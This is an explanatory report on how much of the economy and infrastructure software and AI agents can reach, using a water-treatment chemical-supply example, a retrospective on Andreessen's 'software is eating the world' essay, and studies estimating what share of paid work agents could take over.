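# How much of the economy and infrastructure software can reach

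## What it means for software to reach something

A software interface is any channel through which a computer program can get information from a system or act on it, such as a bank's website or the control screen in a power station. Some interfaces are designed for people, who read a page and click on it. Others, such as application programming interfaces (APIs), are designed for programs. An API specifies which requests a program may send and what it will get back. For example, a weather service's API takes a location and returns just the forecast data. A program can also use a screen meant for people by reading the page and moving the pointer, so software may still be able to use a system that has no API.

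Cloud services and networked devices have extended these interfaces well beyond the office computer. A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over a network. NIST, the US standards institute, lists "on-demand self-service" as one of five essential characteristics of cloud computing, meaning that a customer can get server time or storage automatically, without dealing with a person at the provider. A networked device is a physical object with a small computer and a network connection, such as a thermostat, a van's tracker or a pump. A program can find out something about the physical world through a device that has a sensor, and change something there through one that has a motor or a switch.

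AI agents are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. They act through the same channels as any other program. A channel can exist even if a particular agent lacks the skill or permission to use it. For example, software can reach a warehouse door with a networked lock, even if most programs don't have the unlock code.

Suppose a town water works disinfects its water with sodium hypochlorite, essentially strong bleach, stored in a tank. Someone or something has to read the tank's level, order more bleach, pay for it, deliver it, unload it and adjust how much goes into the water. Software handles some of these steps completely and does very little in others.

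### Read, transact, actuate

Software can reach something at three levels, and a car-rental app does so at all of them. Reading means getting information, as when the app shows where the nearest car is. Transacting means changing a record or an obligation, as when the app books the car and the customer then owes money. Actuating means moving or switching something physical, as when the app unlocks the doors.

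Mistakes generally get harder to undo as the grade rises. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise a task midway, puts reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page in one class because none of them changes the world. It reserves "irreversible" for actions that can't be offset, or only at a prohibitive cost. A refund or cancellation can offset most transactions, but many physical actions have no offset. For example, closing a valve doesn't bring back the liquid that has already gone through it.

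Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help;
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A program that overwrites a line in the water works' private stock list can meet all of these conditions, provided it saved the old line. An order for hypochlorite fails them once the supplier has received it and perhaps loaded a truck. The works can still cancel, possibly for a fee, but cancelling only compensates for the order and doesn't restore the earlier state. After an overdose, the plant may have a perfect record of what the water was like before, but no command can return the water to that state. Waghmare and Sufi put changes of physical state in a class they call "hard to recover", where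 recovery takes a person, an outside process or unbounded effort.

Even changes to plain records are harder to undo cleanly than an undo button suggests. In one experiment, a program edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters then restored the file from a saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test.

The ordering of the grades has exceptions. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate applications through their screens, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible alongside physical effects, and a finished payment can be harder to reverse than turning on a lamp. Reading can also be an exception, because although it changes nothing by itself, a program can pass on what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi class disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, since restoring a backup doesn't erase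 what the recipients have learned.

Their registry of 536 agent tools gives a rough idea of how many have effects that can't be undone. Their draft labels class 62% of the tools as having no outside effect and 21.5% as irreversible, which is 57% of the 203 tools that do change something. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with AI assistance, his ratings matched the draft for only 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo and six as easier, so the draft may well understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

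The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes some of these distinctions with four labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside entities. The labels are hints that a tool's developer may get wrong or leave out, and a missing label defaults to the worst case. The scheme separates reading from changing quite well, but it has no label for actions that a later refund or cancellation could offset, which include much of ordinary commerce.

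Agents' use of tools has moved from reading towards acting. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,436 public MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action tools. Measured by downloads, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools after downloading them. The action category includes both editing a file and steering a drone, so the rise doesn't show how much of the new activity is physical. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files.

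### Who can use an interface

Interfaces also differ in who may use them. Some are open to anyone, like a public weather forecast. Others require an account, like a chemical supplier's ordering site, where the water works logs in under its own name and orders on its own credit terms. Others can be reached only from inside a private network, where the controller that runs a dosing pump is normally connected.

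This access class does not depend on the grade. The level in the hypochlorite tank is only a reading, yet at many plants nobody outside the building can get it. An owner can move an interface from one class to another. *Telemetry services*, a sales page from the chemical distributor Univar Solutions, offers a tank sensor that sends levels and reorder points to a password-protected web server. The customer can check the tank from a computer or phone, feed the data into its own business software, and choose automated replenishment. A plant that buys the service moves its tank level from the private network to the account-holder class, where any program with the right credentials can read it from anywhere.

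### Three meanings of "needs no human hands"

People who describe a process as automatic can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the person giving the instruction does no physical work. CoreChem's *Telemetric Monitoring System* is an example. The customer no longer checks the tank or places orders, and CoreChem says the customer's only remaining task is to sign the bill of lading (the shipping document) when the chemical arrives. But the supplier's customer-service staff now do the checking and ordering, by watching the levels remotely and arranging each shipment.

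Saying that software can reach something may mean that it can order the labour needed there. Ordered labour is physical work that people or machines do because software requested it and paid for it. A program that books a courier is using ordered labour, whether a person or a robot carries the parcel. On the website RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, AI agents hire people directly. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that an agent searches profiles by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays when the person has done it. Tasks have included checking whether a shop's address exists. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, one agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

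The amount of work that passes through the site is much less clear. By the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026, while Semafor put the number of job ads in February at a little over 11,000. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing in that time. RentAHuman's company profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, mentions live deployments that include an AI-managed laundromat, but describes them partly as experiments. The number of sign-ups shows how many people might like to be hired, but is poor evidence of how much an agent can get done. Couriers, taxis and delivery apps are a far larger source of on-demand labour.

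In the strictest sense, software reaches something when nobody has to do anything by hand between the instruction and the effect. Renting a cloud server usually qualifies, and so does changing the speed of a dosing pump. Technicians installed the server and the pump and will have to repair them, but the strict sense covers only the steps that a particular instruction sets off. If it also counted installation and repair, nothing in the economy would qualify. Software still depends on people for this upkeep, but over months or years.

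### The water works, step by step

With these distinctions the chemical supply looks like this:

| Step | Grade of reach | Access class | Human hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tank level | Read | Private network, or account holders if the supplier hosts the data | None |
| Order hypochlorite | Transact | Account holders | None at the works; perhaps staff at the supplier |
| Pay | Transact | Account holders | None, unless someone has to approve the payment |
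| Get it delivered | Transact, which sets off ordered labour | Account holders | A driver |
| Unload it | Read; at some sites also a remote shut-off | Private network | The driver and the works' own staff |
| Adjust the dose | Actuate | Private network | None at that moment; staff on call |

The chain breaks at unloading, because people have to check the load and connect the hose. CFPUA, the public water utility around Wilmington, North Carolina, requires its suppliers to send a colour photo ID of the driver for bulk deliveries to its Sweeney plant. The driver removes the numbered seals only after an operator has checked in the load, and utility staff watch. On Massachusetts's *Chemical Delivery Inspection Form*, the person receiving a load compares the supplier, the chemical's name and its identification number with the paperwork, and looks for the driver's initials and the laboratory's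 signature. The form also warns that the quantities on the vendor's papers are estimates and that scale weights are more accurate. Somebody then has to connect the hose to the right tank, because bleach that goes into a tank of acid gives off chlorine gas.

The law allows more remote operation than these procedures do. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a qualified person to attend while a tank truck unloads a hazardous chemical, normally within 25 feet. That person may instead watch from a control station through cameras or instruments, if the station can close the shut-off valves and unloading stops at once when the monitoring fails. Another option is to use a hose whose ends seal within one second of a rupture, provided someone physically inspects the operation at least once an hour. Software can therefore do much of the watching, but at an ordinary plant people still couple the hose.

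Adjusting the dose is physical too, but software does it routinely. A programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that reads sensors and runs pumps, changes the feed rate. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* allows a plant to run with nobody on site only if the distribution system holds enough stored water to give people time to respond to a problem. A bad dose can't be undone, but this delay lets staff catch it before the town drinks the water. Unattended plants that treat for acute contaminants also need a manual override, standby operators, a daily visit, and alarms for problems such as chemical feed outside the desired range. If the plant draws on surface water, the supplier must first demonstrate the system for six months.

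### Measuring coverage

To say how much of an economy software can reach, one needs a weighted average. For a grade of reach g, coverage is

C_g = Σ (w_i × r_i,g)

where w_i is the weight of activity i in some total, r_i,g is the part of that activity that software can reach at grade g, and the weights add up to one. The total is the base. It might be sales, work hours, wages or a number of devices, and the choice can change the answer more than any improvement in the measurements.

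In a hypothetical economy with two industries, software can carry out 90% of the transactions in wholesale trade and 10% of those in home care. Wholesale trade has high sales and few workers, while home care has low sales and many workers.

| Base | Weight of wholesale | Weight of home care | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Wages | 45% | 55% | 46% |
| Work hours | 30% | 70% | 34% |

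The technology is the same in every row, but each measure weights activities differently. Sales give more weight to activities that move a lot of money, hours to those that occupy a lot of people, and wages to the hours of better-paid people. A count of devices is odder still, because it treats a bedroom thermostat and the controller of a city's main pump as equal and gives no weight to a home-care visit that involves no device. Stein's data show the same effect in a real case, where software-related tools are 67% of the agent tools that developers have published but 90% of downloads.

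Figures like these can't be meaningfully added together. The 74% of sales and the 34% of hours describe the same wholesale orders in different units. Total sales also count some goods more than once. If a maker sells hypochlorite to a distributor, who sells it to a water works, it is counted twice in total sales, but the hours spent making it are counted only once in total hours.

Another limit of coverage is that it averages over activities, while most outcomes need every step to work. If steps succeed independently, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their separate chances. If software can reach each of five steps in 90% of cases, that chance is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A sixth such step lowers it to 53%.

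The 59% figure rests on the strong assumption that failures at the five steps are independent. If the same places fail at every step, say small towns that have neither a tank sensor nor an electronic account with a supplier, then 90% of places can complete all five. If no place fails at more than one step, only 50% can. Real failures probably cluster to some degree, which would put the true figure above 59%, but finding out would require measuring whole chains.

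The result is worse for the water works, because one of its factors is close to zero. Suppose software could complete five of the six steps everywhere without manual work, which is a generous assumption because the delivery needs a driver. Average coverage would be 83%, but the share of deliveries that reached the tank without manual work would still be zero. Allowing ordered labour would include the driver, whom the works pays for through the price of the chemical, but not the operator who checks the load at the gate, who is on the utility's payroll and whose work no program has ordered.

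## The 2011 claim that software would take over every industry

The best-known claim about how far software would spread through the economy comes from *Why Software Is Eating the World*, an essay Marc Andreessen published in the Wall Street Journal on August 20, 2011. Andreessen was a venture capitalist who had helped write the first widely used graphical web browser. He wrote that software companies were "poised to take over large swathes of the economy". He expected software to disrupt "many more industries" over the next ten years, with new Silicon Valley companies responsible in most cases. The title became a slogan, and people often take it to mean that software would take over every industry, which is a stronger claim than the essay makes.

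### The argument in 2011

Andreessen thought the technology had finally become good and cheap enough for software to take over industries. More than two billion people used broadband, up from perhaps 50 million a decade earlier, and he expected at least five billion to own smartphones within ten years. Starting a company had also become much cheaper. In 2000, a customer of his cloud company, Loudcloud, paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic internet application. By 2011, running the same application on Amazon's cloud cost about $1,500 a month.

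Many of Marc Andreessen's examples of industries that software had already changed came from media and communication. Amazon had beaten the bookseller Borders, Netflix had beaten the video-rental chain Blockbuster, and digital channels' share of music revenue had risen from 2% in 2004 to 29% in 2010. He also named physical industries that now depended on software, including cars, oil and farming, and described FedEx as "a software network that happens to have trucks, planes and distribution hubs attached". He thought health care and education were "next up", although both had long resisted change by entrepreneurs.

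The essay was also a reply to people who thought technology shares were in a bubble. Andreessen pointed out that Apple's shares cost only about 15.2 times its yearly earnings, roughly the same as the wider market. That point is sound, but the worry was about the valuations of young private companies, and Apple's share price is little help in judging what Groupon or Zynga was worth. He also argued that a bubble can't exist while people are constantly shouting "Bubble!" This argument is weak, since plenty of people had warned about the 1990s boom while it was still growing.

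Andreessen had a financial interest in this argument, which he disclosed. His firm had invested in Facebook, Groupon, Skype, Twitter, Zynga and Foursquare, and was also backing start-ups in health care and education. He personally held a stake in LinkedIn.

### Three claims and how they turned out

The slogan merges three claims:

- software companies displace the established firms in an industry;
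- established firms come to run on software;
- the product itself becomes software, as when a music CD becomes a stream.

Andreessen drew similar distinctions in a 2021 Noahpinion interview, *Marc Andreessen, VC and tech pioneer*. In his account, a product first becomes software, then its producers become software companies, and finally the company with the best software wins. He now accepted that the winner could be an established firm, though he doubted that most could adapt. He also listed health care, education and housing among the areas that software had touched least.

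The table scores the industries in the 2011 essay on each claim. The scores are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Industry | Software firms displaced established ones | Established firms run on software | Product became software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Yes | Yes | Partly | Borders closed its last shops in 2011, but print still outsells e-books |
| Home video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blockbuster's owner shut the last company-run US shops by early 2014 |
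| Music | Partly | Yes | Yes | Streaming passed half of US recorded-music revenue in 2016; the big labels survived |
| Video games | No | Yes | Yes, before 2011 | Take-Two, an older publisher, bought Zynga in 2022 |
| Film production | No | Yes | Partly | Disney had already bought Pixar, in 2006 |
| Photography | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012 |
| Direct marketing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Google led online advertising in 2024; Groupon had shrunk |
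| Telecoms | No | Yes | Partly | Microsoft closed Skype in 2025; AT&T and Verizon remain |
| Recruiting | Partly | Yes | Partly | Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016 |
| Cars | No | Yes | Partly | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020; Toyota sold the most cars in 2024 |
| General retail | Partly | Yes | No | Walmart was still the largest US retailer in 2024 |
| Parcel delivery | Partly | Yes | No | Amazon had overtaken FedEx and UPS in US parcels by 2023 |
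| Airlines | No | Yes | No | The four largest US airlines of 2024 all predate the essay |
| Oil and gas | No | Yes | No | Exxon Mobil was still the largest US oil company in 2024 |
| Farming | No | Partly | No | Deere, founded in 1837, unveiled a driverless tractor in 2022 |
| Finance | No | Yes | Yes | JPMorgan Chase was the largest US bank in 2024 |
| Health care | No | Partly | No | Among the least changed sectors in 2021 |
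| Education | No | Partly | Partly | Among the least changed sectors in 2021 |
| Defence | No | Yes | No | Lockheed Martin was the largest US defence contractor in 2024 |

On this scoring, software companies clearly displaced established firms in four of the 19 industries, and the product clearly became software in five. But established firms now run largely on software in 16 of them.

Reviewers disagree about some of the companies. *Marc Andreessen made a dire software prediction 15 years ago* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, lists Skype's takeover of telecommunications among the predictions that came true. Fast Company puts Skype with Zynga and Groupon among the disruptors that failed to take over their industries, although it thinks Andreessen's larger point held up. Fast Company is right about Skype. Internet calling did spread, but Skype didn't replace the phone carriers and no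 longer operates. All three firms were in Andreessen's portfolio, while Amazon, Netflix and Google, which support his case much better, were not among the holdings he disclosed.

### What the economy-wide figures show

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP figures, used to estimate the size of the "digital economy". It put the share at 7.8% of GDP in 2005 and 9.6% in 2019, according to ITIF's *Digital Economy Accounted for 9.6 Percent of GDP in 2019* (2022). *New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021* (Highfill and Surfield, 2022) reported 10.3% for 2021, and BEA's estimate for 2022 was 10.0%. BEA revised its data between those last two estimates, so the dip may not be real. BEA discontinued the series in July 2024, according to its *Discontinued or Delayed Statistics*, so there is no later official figure.

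This 10% is a poor measure of how much of the economy uses software. It covers computer hardware and software, telecoms, cloud and other paid digital services, and the margins that shops and wholesalers earn on online sales. Software made up only 24% of the total in 2022, according to BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023). A hospital that keeps all its records electronically adds only the technology and digital services it buys. The 10% figure is better evidence on the first claim. The sector took 14 years to gain about two percentage points of GDP, so it isn't taking over the economy quickly.

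Business investment is a closer measure of the second claim, because it includes software spending by firms of every kind. Software made up 13.1% of US business investment in 2011 and 17.8% in 2025, calculated by dividing FRED's *Private fixed investment* series for software by the total in its *Private Nonresidential Fixed Investment* series. The share rose by 4.9 percentage points in the 14 years before the essay and 4.7 points in the 14 years after, so on this measure the trend Andreessen described was well under way by 2011 and didn't speed up afterward.

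For particular industries, BEA (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics split US growth into what came from more labour, what came from more capital (including software), and a remainder called total factor productivity. The remainder should rise when firms find better ways of working. The table gives average contributions to US growth from 1997 to 2024, in percentage points a year.

| Industry | Total | Labour | Capital | Productivity |
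|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 0.144 | −0.005 | 0.048 | 0.101 |
| Outpatient health care | 0.124 | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.015 | −0.001 |
| Educational services | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.007 | −0.006 |
| Construction | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.022 | −0.057 |

Retail grew while using slightly less labour. Health care and education grew mostly by adding labour, which one would not expect if software had transformed them, though outpatient care did have some productivity growth. Construction, which the essay didn't mention, did worst, and its drag on productivity grew from 0.05 points a year in 1997–2021 to 0.10 in 2021–2024. BEA notes that economists haven't agreed on whether construction really got worse at building, whether regulation held it back, or whether the statistics mismeasure it. Productivity is only indirect evidence about software, since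 a hospital could computerise everything and still need as many nurses.

### Was it true only of information?

The best case for Andreessen rests on the second claim. Nearly every large firm, including oil companies and airlines, now depends on software to set prices, schedule work, keep records and make payments. In the 2021 interview, Andreessen answered the objection that software isn't a house or a hospital by calling it "a lever on the real world". Lyft's code, for example, gets drivers to move passengers around a city. National statistics can miss much of this. Highfill and Surfield say that BEA's estimates didn't comprehensively include the fees of platforms such as Uber and Lyft. Andreessen was also right in 2011 about an important exception. He wrote that in industries with a heavy physical component, such as oil and gas, software would mainly be an opportunity for established firms.

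The case against him is that the other two claims came true mainly where the product was already information. Text, sound, pictures, advertisements and bank balances can all travel over a network, so a company with better software can deliver the whole product. Amazon did overtake FedEx, but it needed warehouses, vans and many drivers because parcels have to be moved physically.

Andreessen instead attributes the lag in some sectors to barriers to innovation. He told Noahpinion that he was optimistic about technology where "software-driven innovation is allowed", and his final stage assumes a market free of monopoly and regulatory capture. Regulation surely slows change in hospitals and schools, but his condition makes the thesis hard to test, since one can blame regulators for almost any industry that hasn't changed. Regulation also doesn't explain why software hasn't replaced the crops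 grown on lightly regulated farms. The record better fits the narrower reading that software has spread into the running of almost everything but has replaced products, or the firms that make them, mostly in information-heavy work.

### The 2026 fall in software shares

In early 2026 investors began to fear that AI would displace software companies, as software companies had displaced Borders. One trigger was Anthropic's release of plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork agent automate legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis tasks, according to The Star's *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). By February 5 the S&P 500 software and services index was on course to lose more than $950 billion in market value since January 28, according to Singh's *U.S. software shares extend declines on mounting fears over AI disruption*. Shares in many leading business-software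 companies fell by 20% to 40%, even though most software firms had met or beaten earnings forecasts, according to Chessum's *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice* (2026). Investors were therefore reacting to losses they expected in the future.

Lichtenberg sets out three fears that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley identified. Vendors often charge for each employee who uses a program, so a customer that needs half the staff also needs half the subscriptions. Customers might use AI to write their own software. And an AI agent might fetch data and carry out tasks across many programs, leaving people with little reason to open them. The analysts thought the market had overreacted, and Andreessen's own firm agreed. *Death of Software. Nah* (Sinofsky, 2026), written at the firm, rejected the idea that software was dying, though the firm invests in software companies and has an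 obvious interest in that view.

US software shares recovered from the fall and reached their highest level of the year in early October, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026). *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that one software fund had risen 41% since April. Neither the fall nor the rebound shows whether the fears were right. The dispute was about which companies would earn money from software. AI models are software too, so even the pessimists expected more work to go through software.

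### Running on software without being open to it

Andreessen predicted in the essay that the global economy would be "fully digitally wired", which is the closest he came to addressing reach, but he didn't discuss who would be able to use those connections. A firm can run entirely on software that only its own staff and programs can use. For example, a customer's program can book and track a FedEx shipment because FedEx offers interfaces for both, but it can't reroute one of FedEx's planes. Similarly, software may control a car's engine and brakes while the maker accepts remote commands only from its own servers.

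The same problem limits the agents that worried software investors. An agent that replaces a sales program's screen still needs the customer records behind it, and the company that hosts those records can refuse, charge for access or allow reading but not changes. Spending figures don't measure this kind of access, because software's share of business investment could be the same 17.8% whether firms opened their systems to every customer's program or to none.

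## How much paid work needs no hands

Software spending measures what firms buy, not how much of people's work could be done through a computer. To estimate that, economists split jobs into tasks and ask which ones need a physical body. Most start from O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The February 2026 release describes 18,796 tasks in 923 US occupations.

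### From task descriptions to a percentage

Researchers start by labelling every task, for instance as doable from home or as needing physical presence. Recent studies have mostly used language models to do this.

Tasks also need weights, since some fill a worker's day and others come up once a year. O*NET surveys workers on how important each task is, from 1 to 5, and how often they do it, from 1 (yearly or less) to 7 (hourly or more). Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, multiply the two scores. A hypothetical water-plant operator with three tasks would look like this:

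| Task | Importance | Frequency | Weight | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log meter readings | 3 | 6 | 18 | Yes |
| Order chemicals | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Inspect pumps on foot | 5 | 6 | 30 | No |

Software can do two of the three tasks, but those two account for only 30 of the 60 points, so the occupation scores 50%. The researcher then averages these scores across occupations, weighting each by the number of people in it or by their wages. Both steps use the same weighted average as the coverage formula.

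The weights only roughly approximate time. An hourly task gets seven times the frequency score of a yearly one, although a full-time worker does the hourly task about 2,000 times as often. The formula also leaves out how long each task takes. The result is therefore a share of total weight, although Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call it a share of "task time".

### Jobs that people could do from home

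The best-known early estimate dates from the pandemic. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of US wages, according to the research group Epoch AI. By those figures, jobs that could be done from home paid about 45% more on average than other jobs. Dingel and Neiman judged whole occupations from survey answers about working conditions, such as whether workers used email less than once a month or were outdoors every day.

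Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label O*NET's individual tasks instead, and it marked 34% of them as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%. If remote tasks were scattered at random, the top five would all be remote in about 0.5% of occupations (0.34^5). Remote tasks therefore cluster heavily in certain jobs, but most jobs still include something important that a person has to be there for.

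The 13% is much lower than Dingel and Neiman's 37%, and Epoch AI suspects the gap comes from the studies' different purposes. Dingel and Neiman asked what people could do from home in an emergency, when a video call with a doctor was good enough, while Epoch AI asked what an AI with a computer might take over.

### Physical hours and labour costs

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), from McKinsey's research institute, measures work in hours rather than jobs. It estimates that about two-thirds of US work hours are spent on non-physical activities and about 35% on physical ones. Physical tasks take up more than half the working time of about 40% of US workers, including drivers, cooks and healthcare aides.

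Software can't reach all non-physical work. About a third of the non-physical hours draw on social and emotional skills, and some of that work has to be done in person, such as a teacher calming a class. Yee and colleagues estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, 44% with software agents and 13% with robots. They include technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and they expect adoption to take decades in some cases.

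MSCI's *AI’s Job Prospects* (2026) estimates how much of the labour cost AI could automate at each of 7,983 companies from a world share index. For the median company, the estimate is 44.4% if AI can handle only text, numbers and media. It rises to 50.5% if sensors also let AI monitor physical conditions, and to 67.5% if AI can handle objects as well. About a third of the cost still remains, partly because MSCI assumes that people will keep making the consequential decisions. On this model, companies spend far more on labour to move objects than on labour to monitor physical conditions.

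McKinsey sells advice to businesses and its partners fund the institute, while MSCI sells data and analysis to investors. These commercial interests are a reason for more caution about their automation figures, which rest on judgements about what AI can do, than about McKinsey's simpler split between physical and non-physical hours.

### The Agent Delegability Index

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index, published in October 2026, comes closest to asking what a program could do on its own. It considers AI agents that were publicly available that month, which can browse the web, run code and operate a desktop but have no robot body. Two of Anthropic's Claude models placed every O*NET task at one of four levels:

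- **No meaningful role:** the agent can't do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- **Augmentation:** a person does the task, with AI helping at each step.
- **Partial delegation:** the agent completes substantial steps by itself, but a person has to do at least one essential step or check the work.
- **Full delegation:** the person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

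When the two models disagreed, the index used the lower level. It weighted the results by employment in 146 countries with 2.3 billion workers. On this measure, people could delegate 35.2% of the world's task time at least partly and 2.5% fully.

The result depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. Half of all task descriptions reached at least partial delegation, but O*NET describes office work in much more detail than farm work. Only 193 of its 18,796 tasks belong mainly to skilled farming, forestry and fishing, an occupational group that includes a large share of workers in poor countries.

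The delegable share is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones, with the United States at 51.9% and India at 27.8%. Each occupation gets the same score in every country, so these gaps come almost entirely from differences in the mix of jobs. Clerks score 78.3% and professionals 69.9%, compared with 17.4% for skilled agricultural workers and 12.3% for labourers and others in elementary occupations. Payroll clerks score 100% and stonemasons 0%.

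#### What stands in the way

The models also marked which barriers apply to each task, and a task can have several. The physical barrier applies to most of the task weight in manual and service work, from 72% in service and sales to 94% in elementary occupations. Some of these tasks can still be partly delegated, since an agent may be able to do the paperwork around a physical job.

In office work the most frequent barrier is access: an agent couldn't ordinarily get into the computer systems, records or locations that the task requires. This barrier covers 64% of task weight for professionals and 74% for managers, so much of the work is out of an agent's ordinary reach even where it needs no hands. The access flag doesn't distinguish a locked database from a building that someone has to visit.

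The index rates what an agent could do if it had access. The 35.2% therefore estimates the share of work that agents could at least partly take over if the owners of the necessary systems gave them access. The share that agents can reach today is probably a good deal smaller.

Responsibility and trust are the other two barriers. Law, licensing or professional liability requires a person to do or sign off on tasks that make up 45% of professionals' task weight, but only 11% of clerks'. This helps explain why clerical work has the largest share that can be fully delegated.

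#### How far to trust it

The choice of rating model changes the result more than any choice of weights. The world share is 35.3% using Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings alone and 51.4% using Claude Haiku 5.5's alone. The published 35.2% is close to Sonnet's figure because the index takes the lower of the two ratings.

The prompt's wording also affects the ratings. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under a neutral prompt and 56.8% under a prompt describing it as a coding agent with tools. The neutral ratings agreed much better with those of a group of human raters, which supports the lower figure. But those raters, led by one of the two authors, rated 45.7% of 300 tasks as at least partly delegable, compared with the index's 36.7%.

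The human raters disagreed with the index most about full delegation. They rated 50 of the 300 tasks at the top level, and the index put 42 of those one level lower. The 2.5% therefore depends heavily on whether a person still has to check the finished work, and a slightly looser standard could make it several times higher.

The index also failed one of its own tests. Earlier studies measured "exposure", usually meaning whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said in advance that their index would add little if its correlation with exposure was above 0.80. The correlations with two leading measures were 0.93 and 0.89. The index's ranking of occupations therefore adds little to earlier work, and its more useful contributions are the barriers and the split between partial and full delegation.

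Its figures for poor countries are probably too high, because it assumes that workers there do the same tasks as American workers. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate the O*NET tasks separately for 124 countries, based on whether automation would be feasible under local conditions. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the ratings changed from automatable under US conditions to not automatable locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. The model's explanations often cited a lack of machinery, digital records and connected systems. For example, a clerk who keeps a paper ledger has the same occupation code as one who uses accounting software, but software can't read the paper ledger.

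In the atlas, the automatable share of tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. Its totals aren't directly comparable with the index's because the atlas also includes machines and simple rule-based software.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What counts | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dingel and Neiman | Jobs that people can do entirely from home | US jobs | 37% |
| Dingel and Neiman | The same jobs | US wages | 46% |
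| Epoch AI | Tasks that people can do remotely | US tasks | 34% |
| Yee and colleagues | Non-physical activities | US work hours | About 67% |
| Yee and colleagues | Activities that software agents could automate | US work hours | 44% |
| MSCI | Work that AI could automate with language abilities only | Labour costs at the median company | 44.4% |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Tasks that an agent could do at least partly | Task weight in world employment | 35.2% |
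| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Tasks that an agent could do fully | Task weight in world employment | 2.5% |

McKinsey's 44% and MSCI's 44.4% match by coincidence. McKinsey's figure is a share of hours across a whole country, while MSCI's is a share of pay at large companies around the world. MSCI's median also gives a company with a thousand employees the same weight as one with a million.

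The standard for counting a task can matter even more than the base. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's figure for the United States is 51.9%, well above Epoch AI's 34%, although an agent without a body should hardly be able to do more than a person working from home. Their figure is probably higher because their index counts a whole task as delegable when an agent can do substantial steps of it. When the index counts only the part the agent could take over, the world figure falls from 35.2% to 29.5%.

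A reasonable estimate is that a person or program, given access, could do a third to a half of the work in rich countries through a computer. The share is lower for the world as a whole, probably under a third. Estimates of two-thirds include work that involves no lifting but requires people to be present.

### Reachable work and work that AI completes

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents do work that software can already reach. It uses 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had done for paying clients, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. It excludes physical work, such as local photography, and projects that required dealing with people. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

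In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. None of the projects needed hands, so a measure of software's reach would have stayed at 100% while the success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

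Some of the rise by July may have come from better tools. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models a desktop with over 30 professional applications, a way to click and type in them, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. A test like this measures both an agent's skill and its access to software, such as whether it can open a 3D design program.

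These results are hard to reconcile with the Agent Delegability Index's estimate that full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes. The median Remote Labor Index project took a professional 11.5 hours, and in the July tests the models did no worse on longer projects. The 12-minute figure relied on the rating models' guesses about task length. The Agent Delegability Index may well underrate agents on self-contained digital work.

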